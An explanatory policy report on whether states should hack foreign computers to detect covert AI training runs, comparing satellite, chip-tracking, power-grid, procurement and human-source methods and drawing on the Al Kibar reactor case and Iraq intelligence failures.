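# Should states use offensive cyber access to monitor covert AI training?

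## What would it mean to monitor covert AI training by hacking?

An intelligence agency would monitor covert AI training by breaking into computers in another state and looking for evidence that someone there is secretly training a large AI model. Agencies already break into foreign computers for many other purposes. The argument for using this access to monitor AI training comes from researchers who have drafted international limits on AI development. Such limits are worth little unless states can detect one another's violations, and a few of these researchers name hacking as one way to do that. But hacking often relies on software flaws that a government knows about and keeps secret, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including people in the government's own country.

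### Training runs, and why a state might hide one

The AI model behind a chatbot is in effect a list of billions of numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these parameters by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. "Compute" refers both to this arithmetic and to the hardware that does it. The hardware consists of specialised chips, and its capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

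How long a training run takes depends on how many chips share the work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated this for clusters of several sizes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. They assume that each H100 chip sustains just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would need about 32 years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used on its V3 model.

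The table lists their times beside the electricity each cluster would draw. The power figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), except the one for the largest cluster, which comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The figure for 16 chips is scaled down from the published figures.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power draw |
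|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | about 0.02 MW |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | about 0.1 MW |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | about 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | about 10 MW |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | about 130 MW |

A state that wants to hide a training run can use a smaller cluster for longer. A run of 10²⁴ operations can be finished in an afternoon on a cluster that draws as much power as a small city, or in twelve days on one that draws about a megawatt. Larger runs are harder to hide this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "large-scale" for thousands of chips working for several months. At MIRI's assumed rate, 5,000 chips running for three months would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations and draw five megawatts or more continuously.

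Even without a treaty, a government might hide a training run to keep rivals from knowing how far along it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger motive under a treaty. The benefits of a more capable model go mostly to whoever builds it, while the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone, so a government that thinks the risk fairly low may cheat even if it would have preferred that everybody held back. Suspicion would also do damage. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also judged in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not yet exist, so the problem that hacking would address may still lie in the future.

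### What a limit on training would forbid

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the training of AI models. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. In November, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

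A government that trains a large model in secret today breaks no treaty, and a rival that hacks in to look is conducting ordinary espionage. The information it gathers could still help with deterrence. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, and they would have to know about a project before they could threaten it.

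The MIRI paper includes a full draft treaty, which gives a concrete idea of what "cheating" might mean. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to report the plan in advance, give officials access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would separately cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

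To make these ceilings enforceable, the draft would require states to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Someone with a cluster just under the limit would need two years to reach the banned level. The draft also restricts research into training methods that need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, which would steadily shrink the cluster needed to cheat. They describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

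The draft's inspection rules bear directly on hacking because either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. A party that suspects a hidden site can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. A refusal would raise suspicion, and Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume a violation from it, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. To get stronger evidence, each of the two powers would use methods that don't need the other's consent. The draft provides for this by having both run independent verification efforts built on their existing intelligence services.

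### From a software flaw to a foothold

Suppose data centres around the world manage their machines with the same program, and a mistake in the program lets an outsider in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the maker did not intend. Until the maker learns of it, the vulnerability is a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to prepare a fix. A working tool that uses the flaw is an exploit. If an agency uses the exploit to get into a particular data centre, it has cyber access, a foothold inside someone else's computers.

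Now suppose the agency's own staff found the mistake. They can tell the maker, who will publish a fix. The fix protects every data centre that installs it, but it also shuts the agency out of its target. Or they can say nothing and keep using the mistake, which is called retention. Hospitals, banks and perhaps the agency's own ministry of defence also run the program, and retention leaves them unknowingly exposed to anyone else who finds the same mistake. The US government has a standing procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

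Hackers do not always need a zero-day. They may get in with a stolen password, an employee's help, or an old flaw whose fix the target never installed. An agency that uses one of these methods can spy without leaving a secret flaw unpatched. But a state hiding a training run from foreign intelligence services would probably guard those computers better than most, so these methods would fail more often and zero-days would matter more than in everyday espionage.

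### Three separate decisions

A government that wants to use hacking against covert AI training faces three decisions, and an argument for one does not justify the next.

A government has to decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret, and it often does so before it has a particular target in mind. The risk falls mostly on people who use the software and have no connection to the government's plans. A government can keep a vulnerability for military use or counter-terrorism and never use it against an AI developer. It could also disclose every zero-day vulnerability it finds and still try to monitor foreign training through stolen passwords and unpatched software, though it would get into fewer systems.

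Monitoring means using cyber access only to collect information. The agency reads and copies data without interrupting the training run. The main risk is that the monitored state discovers the intrusion and responds against the government behind it.

Disruption goes beyond monitoring, in that the state uses its access to stop, slow or corrupt the training. A government can choose to monitor and still rule out disruption. It might instead take what it learns to a treaty body, confront the other government in private, or impose sanctions.

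The MIRI draft shows that a treaty can separate monitoring from sabotage. Its definition of "national technical means", the traditional arms-control term for a state's own methods of checking on others, includes cyber capabilities alongside satellites and aerial imagery. Parties would use these means routinely, within generally recognised principles of international law. Sabotage comes under a different article, on "Protective Actions", which lists cyber operations with the seizure of chips and military strikes. It requires credible evidence of a violation and allows such action only as a last resort. Outside emergencies, states would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must also publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop. Negotiators could remove that article and keep the provision on monitoring. None of the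 draft's fifteen articles deals with retention, so a government could accept the whole treaty without settling which flaws it may keep.

Monitoring and disruption are harder to separate in practice than in a treaty text. Access that lets an agency read files may also let it damage them. In that case, only the agency's own restraint limits it to monitoring, and the other side has no good way to observe that restraint.

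### Who has proposed it

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, make the most developed case. They describe six layers of verification, or largely independent ways to check that a state is keeping an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on the many people involved in a large AI project: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted communications and cyber intelligence.

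Baker and colleagues write that national intelligence could, in principle, help with every part of the task, from checking what a state has declared about its models to finding data centres it has not declared. Unlike most of the other layers, it may also work without the monitored state's cooperation. States without strong intelligence agencies could rely on states that have them. For example, a third country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has its own reasons to watch the other. Baker and colleagues prefer national agencies to an international one, arguing that a treaty body allowed to spy would expose its members to new risks.

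Still, they call national intelligence more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to verify, and they rate its effectiveness as unclear. That is somewhat at odds with their general claim that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. They don't estimate how often cyber intelligence in particular would succeed.

Scher and Thiergart say less about hacking. Their survey covers up to a hundred policies, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, and lists "Cyber operations and communication surveillance" as one way to locate AI chips. In a couple of sentences, they suggest AI developers, data centres and chip producers as possible targets. Elsewhere they doubt that a verification system could rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, whatever the method, and they would rather track chips from the factory onward.

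Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared the methods that eight proposals include for finding hidden computing capacity. They marked six as including satellites, but only two, the papers by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, as including cyber or signals intelligence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which aims to detect both unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, is among the proposals without that mark.

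The count of two is probably too low. The MIRI draft is also among the eight, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave its cell blank, although its definition of national technical means includes cyber capabilities. Counting it makes three, but support is not much broader, because Aaron Scher is an author of both the draft and the earlier survey. So far the idea comes from two small groups of researchers, and no one in this literature has worked out how well it would perform. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of facility at which satellites and power monitoring stop being useful. They make no such estimate for cyber intelligence, and note only that a state could suppress the signals that cyber intelligence relies on.

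A government that uses hacking might discover a hidden training run that satellites, power records and informants had missed. But it may have to leave flaws unfixed in software that its own hospitals and companies use, and build tools that could leak or do damage beyond their target. The other state might also discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack. Whether the benefit justifies these risks depends first on how much the other methods miss.

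## How well can covert training be found without hacking?

Koopmanschap and Barten concede that it is hard to estimate from public information how often an intelligence agency could find a hidden training run. The closest thing to a public test is the work of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that looks for large AI data centres in news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite images. In November 2025, its database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, coverage had reached 46%, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of 30% to 79% for that estimate.

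Koopmanschap and Barten use the earlier figure, which they state as 15% of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Neither figure is a detection rate, because Epoch AI has concentrated on large American sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it had not yet looked for many of the chips that were missing. An intelligence agency would have more staff and better images, but a government hiding a site would not file public permits or announce the site to investors, and Epoch AI depends heavily on both permits and announcements.

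The main methods differ in how small a site they can detect and in whether they need the suspected state's help. The table applies to sites that nobody is actively hiding.

| Method | What it can show | Where it weakens | Monitored state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large buildings, cooling equipment, generators | Below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents | Not needed |
| Chip tracking | How many chips exist and who has them | Chips sold before tracking began | Needed for factories and sites on its soil |
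| Customs and bank records | Large shipments and purchases | Small orders, chips made at home | Not needed for records held abroad |
| Power data | Heavy loads that run day and night | Around 1 MW, or far lower with records for the whole grid | Usually needed |
| Human sources and whistleblowers | Location and purpose | Small sites that few people know about | Not needed, except for formal interviews |
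| Inspections | Chips, records and code on the site | No lower limit, but inspectors must know where to go | Needed |

### What satellite images show

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a building, so analysts look for the equipment that a large computer hall needs: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Cooling is the best clue, and Koopmanschap and Barten use it to explain why satellites can find data centres down to about 10 MW. A site of that size sheds its heat through tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital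 or a supermarket, and a facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single open test, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A better-equipped agency might be good at finding smaller sites, but some larger ones may go undetected. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

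Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It concludes that publicly available images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or watching them operate. In one case, the analyst could check a developer's claim about a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, because the analyst already knew where to look. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

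The same kind of analysis works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a known Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, using satellite images, company statements, and data on the chips available to Huawei.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can deny them its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even at an underground site. They have to be close to the machinery, so they can confirm a suspicion about a particular site but are little use for finding an unknown one.

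Detection is harder when a state is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out in that case, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. At the processing rate MIRI assumes, 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months, a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

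### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer chip tracking mainly because of distributed training, in which several sites work on one model and exchange updates. Their example is a run that needs 100,000 chips, split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, and they think a state could probably hide a site that size. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it.

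One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. With so few suppliers, an agreement could require inspectors to follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. This would work equally well for a cluster of 16 chips and one of 100,000, because inspectors account for each chip separately. It would need the consent of every state with a relevant factory, including China for the chips it makes at home, and it would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

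The best public record of those chips is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so they use a million as a rough upper bound on its size.

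This bound is not very reassuring, because it leaves room for a secret facility nearly as big as the largest known AI data centre. That is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. A site that big would be hard to miss for other reasons, so the more realistic worry is that the missing chips are spread across many small clusters. A million chips would fill 62,500 clusters of 16, the largest size that the MIRI draft lets owners keep undeclared.

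The bound is also softer than it looks. The figure of a million is a judgement about how much further tracing could achieve, and the underlying accounts have large errors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), researchers found in April that they had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. One bookkeeping mistake was as large as the whole bound. (The same entry implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.)

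A more basic problem is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not how they are used. If a company buys chips openly and then lends them to a secret government project, the chips still count as traced. The bound therefore covers only clusters built from chips with no known owner.

### Searching the power grid

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records would reveal covert training. A 10 MW data centre draws power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 100 kW site looks like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the records.

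*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), by Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute, gets a more hopeful result by giving the investigators much more information. It assumes that a government can collect trustworthy measurements from its own national grid, and uses the United States as the example. The investigators are looking for a private but well-funded group that trains a model on many small clusters.

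The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100 chips, to match the MIRI draft. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kW, about as much as 20 American homes use. That load would stand out on any household meter, so the cluster would need a commercial or industrial one.

If the cluster has a meter to itself, investigators can find it from its average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a training run continues around the clock and stays close to 1. Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kW or more, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for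 all of the roughly 490,000 American buildings of this size, investigators would have fewer than 4,000 to visit.

Utilities have found hidden loads like this before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%, first with smart meters and later by comparing the power that entered parts of its network with the power it billed. That comparison only finds unbilled electricity, so it would miss a cluster whose power is billed through a larger customer's meter.

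Most of Parshall's calculations deal with this harder case. Parshall assumes that a cluster can escape the utility's notice only if it makes up less than 20% of the load on its host's meter. A 26 kW cluster then needs a host that averages about 130 kW, and the United States has roughly 235,000 of those.

A large cluster could be hidden in far fewer places. Performing 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s running continuously and drawing 32 MW. Only around fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants, use enough power to mask that. Regulators and statisticians already document these sites in detail, and inspectors could visit them all.

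Parshall allows two years for a training run because a longer one would not be worth starting, since someone who waited could overtake it with better chips and methods. But this assumes that a treaty has already slowed progress. At the current pace, the same formula gives about four and a half months. A developer would need more chips to finish in that time, and inspectors would have less time to find them.

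### Why a few thousand inspections could be enough

Splitting the run into small clusters allows more hiding places, but it also gives inspectors more clusters to find. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips for two years. Suppose these sit among the 235,000 possible hosts. The inspectors don't know which hosts are involved, so they visit hosts at random, without repeats.

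If they visit a fraction *f* of the hosts, each cluster has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping. The chance that all 130 escape is then about (1 − *f*)¹³⁰. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to come down to 5%:

(1 − *f*)¹³⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/130) ≈ 0.0228

About 2.3% of 235,000 is 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year.

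The number is low because the inspectors need to find only one of the developer's 130 clusters. Each cluster has almost a 98% chance of escaping detection, but 5,400 random visits would find about three clusters on average, which leaves about a 5% chance of finding none.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch this way. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 clusters, and the number of inspections needed rises to about 24,000 a year. A run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ needs only one cluster, so inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts, or about 112,000 a year, for a 95% chance of finding it. Random inspections could deter a large dispersed run, but they would be close to useless against one that barely breaks the treaty.

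The estimate of 2,700 visits a year also depends on generous assumptions. If an inspector who enters the right building has an even chance of recognising the cluster, the number of visits doubles. Parshall also tested a crude screen for jumps in monthly electricity use. It missed 17 to 26% of the clusters that should have been large enough to notice, and allowing for these multiplies the number of visits by 1.9. With both corrections, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year, which is still a third of OSHA's total. But Parshall has no data on how often a visit would succeed, and a disguise that fools one inspector will probably fool others too.

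More sensitive instruments might reduce the number of visits. Training makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, and Parshall could often detect this in recordings from two Californian research campuses. The main obstacle is false alarms, because even one a day on each of the country's 200,000 local feeder lines would give investigators six million a month to check.

The study leaves out clusters that run on off-grid power. It also doesn't address whether a government could legally collect all this data. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strictly than it protects households, and that officials can get administrative warrants. Other countries may have different rules.

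### Purchases and people

Trade and bank records can reveal a project before it uses any electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that governments look for chip imports that exceed what a region's declared facilities need, and have banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. Exporting states hold many of these records, so they don't have to ask the buyer's government for them. The US State Department already runs checks before and after some arms shipments through its Blue Lantern programme.

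Such records show who bought the chips more reliably than where they ended up. They are also of little use against a state that makes its own chips. Small orders, such as the 16 chips for one of Parshall's clusters, would attract no attention.

An insider could tell investigators what the computers are for, which they can't reliably learn from images or invoices. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims. The precedents are encouraging, but they come from domestic law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million. An engineer on a secret state project would be taking a much greater risk, and the state could cut off contact with outsiders. Regular interviews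 would give investigators access to staff, but only if the state agreed to them.

Small facilities employ few people, which makes a leak from any one of them less likely, but dispersing training across many sites involves more people and raises the overall chance of a leak. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one repair visit a year, so 130 clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full-time. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice something unusual. A state could fill all these jobs with loyal people more easily than a private company could.

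### What a known site is doing

Investigators who have found a data centre still don't know whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers, and a state could carry out a banned run in a publicly known data centre. Even for American sites, Epoch AI often can't tell who is using the chips, because AI companies rent capacity under secret contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out.

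Inspectors with enough access could do better. Scher and Thiergart describe an audit in which the operator records what every chip does. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work to check the record, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, partly because the two sides would first have to build computers that both trust.

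Power readings might be a less intrusive option, though someone must be allowed to read the facility's meter. Parshall cites Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who could tell training from the everyday running of a model by the rhythm of the power draw at the meter. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more sceptical about relying on power readings when the operator is a determined state.

### When a state refuses access

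Parshall's method suits a government trying to catch a company on its own territory. If the government itself is hiding the training run, it controls the utility, the meter data and the inspectors' access. Parshall claims the result only for "the domestic case", in which the investigators trust the measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other.

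Without hacking, an outside government would have to rely on satellites, trade records and human sources. It would have a good chance of finding a 30 MW site that the other state had done little to disguise. It would probably not find 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, let alone 130 clusters of 16 chips, unless someone disclosed them or the chip records showed a gap.

These small sites are also becoming more useful. Scher and Thiergart report that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this would cut the power needed to train a given model in a given time by a factor of almost five each year. A run that takes a 10 MW site this year might need 2 MW next year, well below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

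*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists energy monitoring as a method that needs no consent, because a state could get another country's grid data through espionage. Getting data for a whole national grid would probably require hacking the utilities.

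## What could cyber access reveal, and how reliable would it be?

Satellites, chip records and power data mostly show hardware. To tell whether a state is breaking a limit on training, a rival government also has to learn what the hardware is doing, and its operators write much of that down. Cyber access could give the rival those records, though they might be out of date, cover only part of the project, or be planted fakes.

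### What each kind of record could show

A monitoring state would want to know whether a hidden site exists, how big it is, what it is for, how capable its model is, and how soon that model will be ready. Baker and colleagues also propose that verifiers check that a declared model's test results are genuine and that known data centres have no unexplained use.

Four kinds of record would help a state monitor covert AI training. Procurement records include orders, invoices, shipping papers and building contracts. Facility records show how much power a site draws and how many machines are running. The other two kinds are staff emails and messages, and project documents such as plans, test results and notes on training methods.

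| Question | Records most likely to answer it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does a site exist? | Procurement | Front companies, purchases that look ordinary |
| How big is it? | Procurement, facility operations | Chips that never arrived, records for only one of several sites |
| What is it for? | Project documents, staff communications | Cover stories, mixed use of the same chips |
| How capable is the model? | Project documents | Weak tests, results that staff exaggerate to please superiors |
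| How soon will it be ready? | Project documents, staff communications | Schedules that slip |

These records are more useful together than separately. Suppose an agency learns from facility records that 1,000 H100-equivalents have run at full load for twelve days, which is enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. But the chips might have been used to run a chatbot, and the agency would need a project document or a staff message to rule that out. A plan for a huge training run is equally weak evidence if nothing shows that the chips arrived.

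Files can also reveal past activity that satellite images may miss. An archive might contain records of a training run that finished a year ago and left no trace on the outside of the building.

The model's capability is probably the hardest thing to establish. A state would guard the relevant documents most closely, and a project's own staff may not know everything their model can do. Even good test results would not show how dangerous the model is. Baker and colleagues point out that governments could verify compliance with a technical rule, such as a maximum score on some test, without knowing whether the rule addresses the risk that worried them.

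### The photographs from Al Kibar

No agency is publicly known to have found a covert training run through cyber access. In the closest precedent, which is nuclear, Israel obtained photographs of the inside of a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the building in September 2007.

American intelligence officials suspected nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria well before they saw the photographs. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) traces contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians back to about 1997. By 2003 the officials judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, and in 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the region around Al Kibar. Analysts then searched satellite images of the area and found a large building near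 the Euphrates.

The images did not show what the building was for. It had no visible cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid a shape resembling North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Older images did not help, because the only good ones were taken after the exterior was complete.

Published accounts of the theft disagree on where and when it happened. According to *Der Spiegel*, as quoted in The New Republic, a senior Syrian official left a laptop in a hotel room in Kensington, London, in late 2006, and Israeli agents installed a program that secretly copied its contents, including construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, drew on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In that account, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign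 intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in the first days of March 2007 and took about three dozen photographs from his computer.

A third version, in Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria*, again places the break-in at a London hotel but dates it to the end of July 2007. If Makovsky is right that Israeli officials showed the photographs to the White House in the spring, that break-in can't be how Israel first got them. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, compares several accounts and follows the Vienna version, adding that the agents also left a program on the computer to keep monitoring it.

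The American briefing is consistent with either of the earlier dates. The officials said the decisive information reached them in spring 2007 and included dozens of photographs. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, and David Siman-Tov come close to confirming the theft in INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*. They write that Mossad operations "in Europe" did most to confirm the suspicion, but they don't name a city or mention a computer.

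The United States checked the photographs in several ways. According to Makovsky, President Bush told the intelligence chiefs that the answer had "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". Analysts compared the photographs with American satellite images, and the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. They also traced a ventilation duct from a room inside the building to the window where it came out, and found that window in the satellite picture. Specialists at the Department of Energy examined the photographs too. A separate CIA team, assigned to challenge the conclusion, decided that the building could only be a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

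The photographs did not show what Syria meant to do with the reactor. It had no power lines and seemed poorly suited to research, which suggested that it was meant to make plutonium for weapons. But the CIA had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush decided that this did not justify an attack and proposed giving Syria an ultimatum instead. Israel had the same evidence and bombed the building. The two countries were close allies and had good monitoring, but they still disagreed about whether to move on to disruption.

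The case is weaker evidence for hacking than it first appears. In all three versions of the theft, the agents reached the computer in person, and they succeeded only because an official had taken secret files abroad and left them unattended. The case shows how valuable stolen files can be, but it gives no reason to think a government must keep zero-days to get them.

It was also slow, as Syria probably began building in 2001, at least five years before the theft. Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret* that some senior Israeli intelligence figures consider the delay Israel's worst intelligence failure since the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Yadlin and Siman-Tov reject that description because Israel found the reactor before it started operating. They have a stake in the answer, as Yadlin ran one of the agencies involved.

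### What inspectors found later

Syria denied that the building was a reactor, buried the ruins, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit for a day in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

The IAEA reached this conclusion mostly without the photographs from inside the building. It relied on the building's dimensions, images of the interior exposed by the bombing, and particles of uranium and graphite from the site. It also found that the pumps by the river could have cooled a 25 MW reactor and that, contrary to Syria's explanation, they had not been connected to a nearby water treatment plant before the bombing. The agency said only that photographs of the reactor vessel released by a member state were "not inconsistent" with its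 own estimates. It could not determine the purpose of three other sites allegedly linked to the reactor.

Firmer proof came only after Assad's government fell. In July 2026, the new Syrian government told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material stored there, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reported that 55 tonnes of this was fuel rods, and that the IAEA now also listed a plant where Syria had made the fuel. Excavation at Al Kibar had also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency's board closed the case on September 9, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026).

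The stolen photographs therefore did show a reactor, but inspectors did not see its fuel until almost nineteen years after the strike. It is still uncertain whether Syria had decided to build a bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the design was very efficient at producing weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged".

### A false alarm and a surprise

Bush was cautious over Syria because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded five months later, and investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

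Part of the error concerned procurement, and procurement records are among the easier ones to steal. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were better suited to conventional rockets. The orders were real, but the tubes were for rockets. Chip purchases could mislead in the same way, because a state might buy the same chips for a secret training run or for an ordinary cloud service. Documents from inside the project would help show which use was intended, as documents from Iraq's rocket programme might have done in 2002.

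The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned itself and who later admitted to lying. Several American assessments repeated the claim, which made the evidence look broader than it was.

The surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025 may be an example of the opposite error. Its R1 model cost far less to develop than leading American models, and its release shook financial markets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning. The officials' surprise doesn't establish that the agencies missed the model,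 since officials may ignore a warning or prefer not to mention one.

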